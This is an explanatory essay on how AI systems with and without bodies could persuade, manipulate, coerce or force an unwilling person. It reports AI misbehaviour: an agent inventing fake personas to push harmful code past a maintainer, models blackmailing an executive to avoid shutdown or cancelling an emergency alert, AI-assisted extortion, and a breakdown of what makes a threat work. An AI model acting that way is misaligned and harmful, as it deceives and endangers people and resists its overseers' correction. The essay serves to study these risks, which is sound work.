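# Persuasion by software and force by robots: how the threat differs when an AI has a body

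## What is the difference between persuading, coercing and forcing someone?

Most artificial intelligence (AI) systems are only software. They produce text, speech and images, and some also act online by sending messages, changing records or making payments. Other AI systems control a robot, a machine with sensors and moving parts that can act on the things and people around it. Researchers call this embodiment. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, distinguish the two kinds by whether they can cause direct physical harm. A robot can hit, cut or maim someone. AI without a body can also do damage, they write, but not directly in the physical world.

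The difference matters most when the person is unwilling, meaning that he has understood the request and refused it. Suppose that a caretaker holds the only key to a building. An AI that is trying to get the door open has asked him to unlock it, and he has said no.

Suppose an AI wants a man to unlock a door. If it has only words, it can tell him that a pipe has burst upstairs, show him footage, and argue that every minute costs the tenants money. It can phone him in the owner's voice and tell him to open the door. It can threaten to send his private messages to his wife. A robot at the door could do all of this through a loudspeaker, but it could also stand in his way, pull the key off his belt, or ignore him and break the door.

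### How much depends on the caretaker's choice

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or chooses by giving reasons or appeals that he can weigh and reject. If the pipe really has burst, the footage is a reason, and the caretaker may still think the plumber can wait for the owner. Manipulation changes a belief or choice by deceiving the person or exploiting a weakness in his judgement. The call in the owner's voice is manipulation, and so is the footage of the burst pipe if the AI made it up. The caretaker still decides, but on false information or in a panic that the AI deliberately caused.

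Coercion means getting someone to comply by threatening to make him worse off if he refuses. A caretaker coerced into unlocking a door turns the key himself, knowing what he is doing. Force acts directly on a person's body or surroundings, so the result does not depend on his choice. Once a robot has the key in its gripper, it can unlock the door even if the caretaker still refuses.

We can tell the four apart by what the caretaker must do to defeat each attempt. He can defeat an argument just by disagreeing. He has to detect a deception, for example by ringing the owner back on a number he knows. If he is threatened, he has to accept the penalty or bet that it will never come. If someone uses force, his opinion won't stop it, and he needs strength, a better lock or help.

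Philosophers have long distinguished coercion from force. Friedrich Hayek, the economist whose views *Hayek's Conception of Freedom* examines, imagined someone tracing a man's signature by physically forcing the man's hand. Hayek held that this man has not acted, whereas a coerced man does act, by choosing the least painful option after someone else has arranged the options so that obeying hurts least.

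Writers define these terms differently, though. Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, treats grabbing, manacling and imprisoning a person as clear cases of coercion. He limits the word "force" to physical means used on a human body, which would exclude the broken door. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, count both manipulation and what they call rational persuasion as persuasion, and they acknowledge that the two are hard to separate in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and shames the client's body in the same session. An experiment that records a change of mind therefore does not, by itself, show whether rational persuasion or manipulation caused it. Threats are easier to tell from manipulation because, as El-Sayed and colleagues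 observe, coercion is overt and manipulation is hidden, so a threat can work on the caretaker only if he notices it.

### Nozick's conditions for coercion

Coercion has the most contested definition of the four. Kiener, in *Coercion*, an entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces most of the modern debate to an essay that the American philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. Nozick took an earlier definition by the legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré and repaired it case by case, until he had seven conditions. He framed them for stopping someone from doing something, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* explain, they also cover getting someone to act. For the caretaker they come to this:

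1. The AI threatens to bring about some consequence if he keeps the door locked, and knows that it is making this threat.
2. That consequence makes keeping the door locked a substantially less attractive course than it was before.
3. Part of the AI's reason for planning the consequence is that it makes refusal worse in his eyes.
4. He opens the door.
5. Part of his reason is to avoid the consequence, or to make it less likely.
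6. He knows that the AI has threatened him.
7. He believes that he would be worse off if he refused and suffered the consequence than if he complied and escaped it.

Most of the conditions on the list are there to rule out a particular case. *Coercion* (2026), a university handout on Nozick's essay, describes several of these cases. In one, someone shouts "One more step, and you are dead!", meaning to shoot, but the hearer stops because he sees a loose rock overhead and takes the shout for a warning. The shouter has not coerced him (condition 6). In another, a man says he will turn off his hearing aid if the speaker utters another word. The speaker falls silent, but he would have lost only his audience by going on (condition 7). Kiener adds a robbery victim who thinks the gun is a fake and hands over the money out of pity for the robber (condition 5).

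Condition 3 separates threats from warnings. If the owner has already decided to dismiss the caretaker unless the door is open by noon, an AI that tells the caretaker this is warning him. If the AI arranged the dismissal so that he would lose his job by refusing, it is threatening him. Nozick discussed a case in between, in which an employer says that he will close the business if his workers vote for a union. Suppose that he really would prefer to close after such a vote, and would do so even if he hadn't announced it, but he announces it to swing the vote. Philosophers disagree about what to call the announcement.

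Under condition 4, coercion has to succeed, so if the caretaker holds out, nobody has coerced him. According to Kiener, most theorists accept this, but Grant Lamond and others think of coercion as a technique that someone can use and fail with. The stricter usage suits a comparison of what each channel can obtain from a person who refuses. Failed attempts can still do harm, though, since a caretaker who holds out may still have his messages sent to his wife's phone.

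A more serious complaint is that Nozick left out the coercer's power, meaning a weapon, the reach to use it, and some protection against bystanders and later retaliation. In *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, the philosopher Scott Anderson sorts Nozick's conditions by the party they describe and finds that the account depends almost entirely on facts about the victim. A man with a real gun and a child with an obvious water pistol could both meet all of Nozick's conditions for the coercer, but only the man can coerce anybody. Even a bluff depends on real power, because a replica gun works only in a world where people have used real ones.

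Power alone does not make a threat believable, either. If the caretaker refuses, sending the messages to his wife will not open the door, so he may reason that the AI would gain nothing by sending them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Coercion* treats this as a general difficulty for threats and lists some ways around it. The threatener may have a reputation to keep up, or may find the penalty very easy to impose. It may also commit itself beforehand, as nuclear powers do when they build automation into retaliation so that no later decision can stop it.

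This complaint also helps with a puzzle about whether machines can coerce. Kiener reports that almost all theorists assume that only a person or group can coerce, and that mere circumstances cannot. An AI doesn't fit comfortably into either category. Nozick's conditions require the coercer to know and intend certain things, and it is unclear in what sense software does. But if coercion is explained mostly by the victim's situation and the coercer's power, the puzzle matters much less in practice. The caretaker is in the same trouble whether or not the thing making the threat has intentions, provided that it can make a demand and impose the penalty.

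### Where a threat ends and an offer begins

A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if he refuses, and an offer is a proposal to make him better off if he agrees. Telling them apart requires a point of comparison, which Nozick called the baseline. A bookseller who says "Pay my price or I keep the book" words his proposal as a threat, but a customer who refuses is no worse off than when she walked in.

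Nozick considered two baselines. The statistical baseline is what would normally happen, and the moral baseline is what morality requires to happen. They usually match. A robber's demand for a wallet at gunpoint is a threat by either baseline, because people normally don't shoot strangers who keep their wallets, and they ought not to. The baselines differ in an example that Kiener calls canonical. A slave owner who beats his slave every morning says he will skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does a certain thing. This is an offer compared with an ordinary morning, but a threat compared with a world in which nobody beats or owns him. When the baselines conflict, Nozick's rule was to use the one the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer not to be beaten or owned, so he faces a threat.

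In a milder version, the AI also draws up the staff roster and has given the caretaker paid overtime every week for a year, though his contract doesn't promise any. Now it tells him that the overtime will continue only if he opens the door. If he refuses, he will earn less than in a normal week but still get everything his employer owes him. He prefers the normal week, so by Nozick's rule this is a threat. Nozick reached the same verdict on a drug dealer who will supply a regular customer only if the customer first beats someone up.

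Critics have objected to this account. The same course's handout on Harry Frankfurt's work, *Coercion* (2026), describes his example of a merchant who raises his prices. The merchant leaves his customers worse off than they were, but he is only making a poorer offer. David Lyons objected that a person's own preference should not settle which baseline applies. David Zimmerman argued that an offer can coerce if the person making it also blocks a better option, as when an employer offers a badly paid job to someone he prevents from finding work elsewhere. Joel Feinberg went further, arguing that a millionaire who offers to pay for a dying child's treatment if the mother sleeps with him is coercing her, even though he did nothing to cause her situation.

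Theorists also disagree about whether coercion must be wrongful. Kiener contrasts the robber's "give me the money or I will shoot" with a police officer's "drop the gun or I will shoot". Some theorists say only the robber coerces. Others say both do, and that the officer may be justified. The second usage is more useful for studying AI, because an observer can establish that a machine coerced someone without first settling who was in the right.

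None of this changes the verdict on the caretaker's private messages, because he doesn't expect them to be published and shouldn't have to. The baseline becomes a problem when the AI controls something he relies on, like the roster, or offers him money he badly needs.

### Taking the key and making him hand it over

Schelling drew the same boundary in military strategy in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. He distinguished taking what you want from making someone give it to you. The only thing that matters about an opponent when you take something is his strength, but making him give it to you depends on what he wants and fears. The power to hurt him is bargaining power, and it is most effective when held in reserve.

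A threat therefore has requirements that using a crowbar does not. The threatener must know what the victim values. The victim must understand which behaviour will bring the harm and which will prevent it and, as people tend to forget, he must believe that he will be spared if he complies. If the caretaker expects his messages to reach his wife whatever he does, he has no reason to open the door. Opening it must also be less bad for him than the penalty.

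Threats can obtain more kinds of things than force can. "Brute force can only accomplish what requires no collaboration," Schelling wrote. A robot can take a key off a caretaker's belt, but if he has hidden the key, someone needs him to say where it is. Schelling's own example is the hold that police use to walk a man to jail. If they disable him with a blow, someone has to carry him. A "come-along" hold hurts only while he resists, so he walks there himself.

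That hold also shows why the instrument alone does not determine the kind of influence. Schelling thought the difference lay in the intent as often as in the instrument. A robot that blocks the caretaker's doorway is using force if the aim is to keep him out of the way while another machine breaks in, but it is coercing him if it will move as soon as he drops the key. An observer who saw only the robot's position could not tell which. Counting injuries would not help either, because a threat that works leaves nobody hurt. Schelling's example was Denmark, where violence made the Danes submit even though the country came through the Second World War almost undamaged by European standards.

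Schelling notes in the chapter that a driver at an intersection can make others give way by threatening a collision, but only if the other driver values his car or his limbs. He added, before machines could drive themselves on public roads, that the threat will not work against an unmanned vehicle. Similarly, the caretaker could threaten a human burglar with a spanner and hope he leaves. A robot does not fear injury, so the caretaker must physically stop it or put pressure on whoever is responsible for it.

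### What a threat model contains

No one can answer "Could an AI get the door open?" without more details. Security specialists specify them in a threat model, a description of who might cause harm, with what abilities and access, against whom, and past which defences.

Harm involving an AI may come from a person who uses it as a tool, or from the AI itself, pursuing a goal that nobody intended it to have. Perlo and colleagues describe people who "jailbreak" commercial robots, which means wording an instruction so that the AI model inside ignores its safety rules. They treat this separately from accidents in which a robot misreads its goal. Restricting the instructions a robot accepts might prevent harm from jailbreaking without preventing these accidents.

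The threat an AI poses depends on its access as well as its abilities. A system that can imitate any voice may still lack the caretaker's number, and a robot strong enough to break the door can't do so from another city. The threat also depends on who is targeted, since one tired man on a night shift is an easier target than three guards who each hold part of a code. Besides the lock, the defences may include the owner's instruction that staff never act on a phone call, a neighbour who hears the noise, and the police. Anderson similarly measures the power of coercers in general against a particular target and in light of what third parties are likely to do.

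Knowing that an AI has a body, then, fills in only part of one entry, its abilities. We would still need to know where the body is, how strong it is, and who is nearby.

### Two channels and four kinds of influence

The caretaker's case does not support the idea that software persuades people and robots force them.

| Kind of influence | Software | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Sends real footage of the burst pipe and explains the damage | Gives the same reasons aloud at the door, or leads him to the leak |
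| Manipulation | Rings him in the owner's voice | Arrives in a fire service's colours and claims that there is a gas leak |
| Coercion | Threatens to release his private messages | Blocks his way out until he drops the key |
| Force | Opens or breaks the door only through a connected machine or another person | Takes the key from his belt or breaks the door |

The robot's column is full because a robot can run the same language software as a phone. Perlo and colleagues expect household robots to repeat the false statements of the models they run, and they imagine one that continually gives its owner small amounts of misinformation. Software without a body can also make threats whenever it has access to something the caretaker values, and much of what people value is now stored on servers.

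Software can persuade and coerce people on its own, but it needs outside help to force them. El-Sayed and colleagues wrote in 2024 that physical coercion, by which they meant violence, force or credible threats of them, was beyond AI at the time, though advances in robotics might change that. Their paper was about text, and the limit on force still holds for text, which cannot turn a lock by itself. One way around this limit is a networked electronic lock. If an AI has gained access to the lock, the AI can open the door without anyone's agreement or the caretaker's key. The lock then does the work of a robot, but only for the few things a lock can do.

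The other way is to get a person to carry out the physical act. The AI might hire, convince, deceive or threaten a locksmith. Schelling noticed that pressure on one person can amount to brute force for another. The bombs that fell on London in 1940 were meant to frighten Londoners, but for Churchill their effect was late trains and lost work. Similarly, if software threatens a locksmith into drilling the lock, it coerces the locksmith but uses force against the caretaker. The AI has got round the caretaker's refusal, but it now depends on the locksmith, who can also refuse.

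## How far can software persuade someone who does not want to be persuaded?

The caretaker has refused, and an AI that makes no threats and has no body can only keep talking to him. Researchers have measured how well chatbots persuade people in writing, but most of their experiments test something milder, such as shifting a volunteer's opinion on a political question or asking for a signature or a small donation.

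### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports experiments in which 19 large language models, the systems that write a chatbot's replies, argued about 707 political issues with a combined sample of 76,977 people. Model size and tailoring arguments to the individual affected persuasion less than many people had feared. Extra training raised a model's persuasive effect by up to 51%, and different instructions raised it by up to 27%. Both worked by getting the model to use more information. The researchers also checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made a model more persuasive also made it less accurate.

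Some of the same researchers then tested AI against people who persuade professionally or competitively. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which they randomly matched 6,923 people with either a human or one of several leading AI models. In the three experiments on opinions, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were writing to a person. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic, and the researchers counted only the change in ratings beyond that group's.

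| Persuader | Preparation | Average shift, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues, after a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | Four rounds of the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | Chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
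| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | About eight more hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have written | 9.7 |
| AI | Instructions to argue with facts | About 13 |

All the human groups except the random workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000. No individual beat the AI either. Among the 275 people who argued in the first two experiments, the highest estimated individual effect was 9.9 points, for a coached debater.

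The AI's lead seems to have come from speed and length. It replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly a debater's length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limits also cut its checkable factual claims from 37 per conversation to about 12, and the number of claims predicted how far people's views moved, for both human and AI persuaders. The count of all claims predicted persuasion better than the count of accurate ones, and participants who read a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to suspect their partner of making things up. Some of what these experiments measure is therefore closer to manipulation than to persuasion, because people changed their minds for reasons that were false.

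Extra claims also bring diminishing returns. The relationship was roughly logarithmic, so tripling the number of claims, from 12 to 37, added about four points. If that trend continued, another four points would require the person to read a total of about 110 claims in a single conversation.

Most of the effect wears off, too. In September 2026 the team surveyed 2,782 of the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. This decay would not matter if an AI needed a door open within the hour, but if it needed the caretaker's help for a year, it would have to keep talking to him.

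### Asking for money and signatures

People risk nothing by rating a policy, but the caretaker might lose his job for opening the door. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people to give up a little money. They gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation. Some talked to one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised over £800,000 for that charity. Others talked to Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model made by Anthropic. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

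Most of that gap came from larger gifts. The share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers. When participants received another pound about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable lasting effect on what they did with it.

Another team with several of the same members tested whether AI could persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and the treatment of pigs (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*). Signing meant entering a name and email address and agreeing to hear from the campaign. Across two experiments with 14,779 adults in the UK, conversations averaging seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one and 19.7 in the other.

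In these experiments, opinions shifted mostly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, but the extra signatures came mostly from people who had. Of eight strategies, supplying facts about the issue was among the best for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Getting people to plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and a model that could mix all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

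So an AI might convince a man that a pipe may have burst and still not get him to turn the key. The petition results suggest that an AI could prompt someone to act if he already agrees with it and hasn't got round to acting, but they are much weaker evidence that it could sway a caretaker who has made up his mind.

### What the participants had agreed to

None of these people had refused anything when the conversation began. They had signed up for a study that paid about £12 an hour, and the conversation was part of it. In the experiments against human persuaders, they could leave after the second exchange, but at most 5% of those who had a partner failed to complete the final questions. The researchers also excluded people who failed an engagement check, which is sensible in a study of arguments but removes the participants who behaved most like someone who has stopped listening.

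The people closest to resisting persuasion were those who opposed a proposal at the start. After talking to the AI, 48% of them supported it, compared with 24 to 34% of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the group. Disagreement alone is therefore not reliable protection. The AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among people who began less favourable to the proposal, perhaps because their views had more room to shift, and somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue.

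Still, opposing a policy in a survey is very different from refusing a request. Someone who moves from 45 to 55 on the scale has switched from opposition to support without giving anything up. A caretaker who rates the idea of unlocking the door at 10 out of 100 would reach only 23 after the AI's average shift of 13 points, and would still leave the door locked.

The actions also required little of participants, and few went against their interests. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that results may differ when more is at stake, as with a vote or a large donation, and that people who would never opt into such a conversation may respond differently. In the petition experiments, the models also had instructions to hide that they were trying to persuade. The caretaker already knows what the AI is trying to get him to do, so the request cannot surprise him.

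### Reaching him, convincing him and getting him to act

Persuasion can also fail because the message never reaches the person. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) borrow the political scientist John Zaller's point that a voter has to receive a message before he can accept it. If an AI is trying to get something done, the person must then also act on what he believes.

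All three steps have to succeed, so their chances multiply. Suppose a tenth of caretakers read the AI's message, a fifth of those believe it, and half of the believers unlock the door. Then one door in a hundred opens. That may be enough for an AI that can write to thousands of caretakers and needs any one door opened, but an AI that needs a particular door opened would probably fail.

Experimenters pay people to complete the first step, as Chen and colleagues did in two surveys with more than 10,000 people in all. In one, some participants talked with a chatbot that argued that immigrants without legal status should qualify for the lower college fees that American states charge their residents, and others watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case. Each raised support by about 13 percentage points, and on a broader index of attitudes more than half of the effect remained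 five weeks later. Whether the chatbot introduced itself as an AI or claimed to be human made no detectable difference, so knowing that he is talking to a machine may not protect a caretaker much. In the other survey, which covered three issues, a newer chatbot did no better than campaign advertisements lasting 30 to 60 seconds.

The team then estimated that, including the cost of getting voters' attention, chatbots would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter and ordinary campaigning $100. But campaigns could expand their usual methods far more easily than they could get large numbers of voters to talk to a persuasive chatbot. Chen and colleagues concluded that chatbots did not yet have substantially greater potential for mass persuasion than ordinary campaigning, but warned that this could change.

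*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports two survey experiments in which seven newer models shifted political attitudes more than standard campaign advertisements did. The experiments show that chatbots have become more convincing to people who read them, but not how many people would read them outside a survey. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise think that 14 minutes of sustained attention would be hard to get outside a paid study.

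Exposure is much less of an obstacle if the target already uses the AI. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week. If the caretaker uses one to draft his emails and plan his shifts, he starts a conversation with it and reads its replies several times a day.

### The maintainer who refused

In July 2026 an AI tried to influence people who were unwilling and had not volunteered for a persuasion study. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was running a computer security exercise for AI agents, which are models that carry out many-step tasks on their own. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how an agent running on Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to slip harmful code into a real, public software project. The agent invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, but the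 maintainer refused. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI believes it did so to complete the exercise.

Reuters' *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'* identifies the student who raised the alarm as Sinan Can Demir, who studies computer science in Texas. After he posted a warning on the project's page, two accounts replied that nothing was wrong and explained at length why he was mistaken. The agent was running both accounts, and Demir thought it was human. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), he began to doubt his conclusion, but then tested the code safely and found that he had been right.

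Two apparently independent users told Demir that he had misread the code. This manipulation had some effect on him, but it failed in the end because he could check the claim without relying on anyone in the conversation, as the caretaker does when he rings the owner back.

One refusal is weak evidence of how often people refuse. AISI had switched off some safety filters and given the agents open access to the internet, and it can't yet say how far the agent understood that its targets were real. AISI found actions outside the limits of the test in 10 of 122 runs, and no resulting harm. It also warns that in several cases the difference between failure and success was small and depended on someone's vigilance. A busier maintainer might have approved the change if no student had happened to be reading the project.

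### Persuasion far beyond human ability

Some people who write about AI risk expect future systems to persuade far better than any human, an ability they call superpersuasion. They disagree about how far it could go, and the possibilities form a rough scale:

1. An AI persuades less well than a friend or a decent salesman.
2. It does as well as an ordinary person who badly wants something, or the best salesman in a showroom.
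3. It matches history's most charismatic leaders, whose followers gave their lives to a cause.
4. It has that charisma with huge numbers of people at once, and fits the appeal to each of them.
5. It can make individuals act wholly out of character, as if under hypnosis, by means that nobody understands.
6. It can produce any behaviour it likes with the right words or sounds.

Current chatbots are more persuasive than skilled human persuaders in text conversations with strangers about policy. That does not make them as persuasive as charismatic leaders, because moving someone 13 points on a survey scale is very different from recruiting him to a cause.

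The best argument that AI could go further depends on trust. *Risks from AI persuasion*, a forum post from the era of the language model GPT-3, accepts that people should be hard to manipulate in a short encounter with someone they have no reason to trust, because evolution would have selected against those who were easy to fool. But a partner or close friend probably shapes a person's views much more than any advertisement does, and an AI companion could spend every evening with its user, which few partners or friends have time to do. An AI assistant that is always right on matters its user can check might also win the user's trust on matters they can't check.

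Such an AI would only need the user to trust it above other sources and come back before the effect faded, so the decay that Hackenburg and colleagues measured might not matter. Practice would also be affordable, since $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute conversations at $20 an hour, from which a model could learn.

The post's author also proposed a hard test. A person is warned that an AI may lie to him and fake its evidence, then talks to it for as long as he likes. The AI passes if he trusts it above his other sources for the next few days. The author gave a 15% chance that developers could build an AI that passes with about half of people at least a year before AI could make long-term strategic plans, and a 30% chance that they could build a companion with the influence of a charismatic partner that early. The author called these numbers "very made-up".

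A more speculative argument starts from the fact that people sometimes kill someone or join a cult. Some brain state must precede each of these acts, and a sufficiently intelligent system might learn to produce it. Researchers can already do something similar to AI models by finding innocent-looking inputs that trigger an output of their choice. But researchers find these inputs most easily when they can inspect the model's internal workings, and nobody can inspect the caretaker's brain that way. An AI would have to infer what it needed to know from his replies.

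Sceptics answer that intelligence can't make up for having so few ways to act. A chess program far stronger than any human would lose to a mediocre player if it could use only half its pieces, and an AI that can only send text may be similarly handicapped. The economist Bryan Caplan is confident that no intelligence, however great, could find ten words that would make him kill himself. Past experience also suggests that people are hard to persuade. *Risks from AI persuasion* notes that MKUltra, the CIA's research programme on mind control, had little success, and that only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017.

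Much everyday persuasion also works by exchange. An employer can offer wages and a friend can offer company, but a chatbot with no money and no body has less to give. Its target can also leave more easily. If the caretaker snubs his brother, he will have to face him at Christmas, but he can close a laptop and forget about the chatbot. Prisoners have years to persuade their guards to release them, yet they seldom succeed. Role-played tests, in which a person plays an AI pleading for its release, are weak evidence either way because the people playing the guards know that no real AI will get out.

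For short conversations with strangers, the experiments support the sceptics. The AI outperformed the best debaters because it gave people more to read, and its lead disappeared when it was limited to as much text as a debater could type. The caretaker can remove that advantage by not reading. The argument from trust remains untested, because the follow-up surveys reached people months after a few short conversations, and none of those people had talked to the same AI every evening in between. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations as a topic for future work.

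Walking away is also easiest when the person does not rely on the AI. The caretaker loses nothing by blocking an unknown number, but if the AI asking him to open the door also manages his shifts, calendar and correspondence, he would have to give up that help to stop hearing from it.

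## Can software coerce a person without a body?

If talking fails, the AI can threaten the caretaker. It can't physically hurt him itself, so it needs to threaten some other harm. It could expose his messages, empty his bank account, delete his files, or tell him that it has paid two men to wait outside his house. As Schelling pointed out, the threat works only if the caretaker believes that the harm will follow if he refuses and won't if he complies.

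Nozick's definition of coercion compares suffering the penalty with escaping it, as if the caretaker knew which would happen. In practice he is guessing, and simple arithmetic shows what he must guess for the threat to work.

### When it pays to give in

Let H be the harm, put in money, and C the cost of complying. Let q be the chance, in the caretaker's eyes, that the harm follows if he refuses, and r the chance that it follows even if he complies. Refusing costs him qH on average. Complying costs him C for certain plus rH on average. He does better by complying when C + rH is less than qH, which rearranges to:

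(q − r)H > C

Suppose he would pay £10,000 to keep the messages from his wife. He thinks there is a 30% chance that the AI will send them if he refuses to open the door, and a 20% chance that it will send them even if he opens it. Opening the door would reduce his expected loss from the messages by (0.3 − 0.2) × £10,000 = £1,000, but it would cost him £2,000, mostly in risk to his job, so he refuses.

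| What changes | Value of complying, (q − r)H | Cost of complying, C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | £1,000 | £2,000 | He refuses |
| The AI proves that it has the messages, and q and r both rise by 0.3 | £1,000 | £2,000 | He refuses |
| He becomes certain that the AI would keep its promise, so r falls to 0 | £3,000 | £2,000 | He complies |
| The AI asks only which nights he is off duty | £1,000 | £500 | He complies |

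The second row is surprising because proof that the AI has the messages makes its threat more frightening but doesn't make its promise any more reliable. The caretaker's reason to comply is the difference between what they expect the AI to do if they refuse and what they expect it to do if they comply.

Software has particular trouble convincing a person that it will drop a threat once they comply. A robot blocking a doorway can move aside, and the person can see that it has moved. But nobody can watch an AI delete its last copy of a file, and an AI that has used someone's messages to make them open a door can come back next week with the same messages and a new demand. Software has less trouble making the threat itself believable, because sending the messages takes almost no effort, and an AI that threatens thousands of people has a reason to carry out its threats so that others will believe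 them.

The condition assumes that the target is calm and able to calculate. A frightened person with a few minutes to decide may never think about r, and a stubborn one may refuse a demand they could easily meet. The condition is therefore more useful as a list of what a threat has to establish than as a forecast of what a particular person will do.

### Blackmail in simulated offices

Much of the worry that an AI might make such threats on its own comes from Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, published in June 2025. The researchers gave AI models control of an email account at a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive, Kyle Johnson, was about to have the AI shut down and replaced, and that he was having an affair. In one test Claude Opus 4 wrote to him, threatening that his wife and the board would receive the details unless he cancelled the shutdown, and promising that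 if he did, "this information remains confidential".

The researchers then ran a text-only version 100 times for each of 16 models. In one condition, the model also had instructions to serve American interests, a goal the company was abandoning. In the other, it had no such goal, and its replacement would have the same priorities.

| Model | Blackmail rate with a conflict over goals | Blackmail rate with replacement alone |
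|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | About 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | About 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | About 0 | About 0 |

When the researchers removed both the replacement and the conflict over goals, no model blackmailed anyone.

These rates come from a scenario that the researchers deliberately designed to limit the models' other options. The emails implied that colleagues had already tried to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive was out of reach, and that anyone who replaced Kyle would do the same. Anthropic had also adjusted the wording until two of its own models misbehaved, so the table is a poor guide to which company's models are safest. The affair and the shutdown appeared close together in a short set of emails, which Anthropic concedes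 may have encouraged the models to use everything they had been shown.

In 500 further runs, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether it was in a test. It blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it said it was being tested. Rates outside the laboratory could therefore be higher than in the tests. But a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer, and Anthropic draws no firm conclusion from the difference.

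The larger limit is that no real person received any of these threats, so the study measured how often models try to blackmail but not whether anyone would give in. By the arithmetic above, Kyle has good reason not to. If he cancels the shutdown, an AI that has just blackmailed him will go on reading his email, so r stays high. If he cuts off its access before it can send anything, q falls to almost nothing. Much depends on whether he can do that in time, since the AI needs only a second to send an email.

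Some models revealed Kyle's affair without threatening him first. Claude Sonnet 3.6 once wrote to his wife about it in a message disguised as an automatic security alert, and Gemini 2.5 Flash once told the whole company. This was sabotage rather than coercion, because Kyle had no chance to comply.

In another version, which Anthropic calls extremely contrived, Kyle is trapped in a server room with too little oxygen, and the model can cancel the alert to the emergency services. Seven of the ten models tested cancelled it in more than half of their runs. The models made no demand of Kyle here either, but the set-up shows how a program without a body could threaten someone with bodily harm if it controlled a safety system.

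According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026), every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a blackmail rate of zero on the test that earlier models failed. Training a model only on examples of good behaviour in similar scenarios reduced misbehaviour slightly, from 22% to 15%. Rewriting the examples so that the model also reasoned about its values reduced it to 3%.

A score of zero on one well-known test is weaker evidence of good behavior than it looks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored close to zero after training on similar scenarios, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models did. The Kyle scenario may also have been in a model's training data. Anthropic could rule this out for its training experiments because it had pretrained those models before publishing the scenario, but that reasoning doesn't apply to models built afterwards.

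*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models from six developers for other failures. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged a simulated research project in 11 of 20 runs. None of the four main case studies involves blackmail, but the study did not repeat the original test, so its results don't settle how often current models from other companies would make threats.

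### Extortion by a person with an AI

Real victims have received threats that an AI helped to prepare. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to break into networks, steal data and demand money for keeping it private. The operation potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin. A person chose to commit the crime and made the threats, but the AI did much of the work, including making tactical decisions such as which data to take.

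The AI's work on the ransom notes closely fits the compliance condition. It read the victims' financial records to decide how much to demand, which keeps C below what the victim stands to lose, and it tailored the threats to each industry's regulations. Anthropic published a simulated ransom note that lists the regulators, competitors and newspapers that will receive the files, offers a sample as proof, presents the price as a fraction of the likely losses, and promises to destroy the data after payment.

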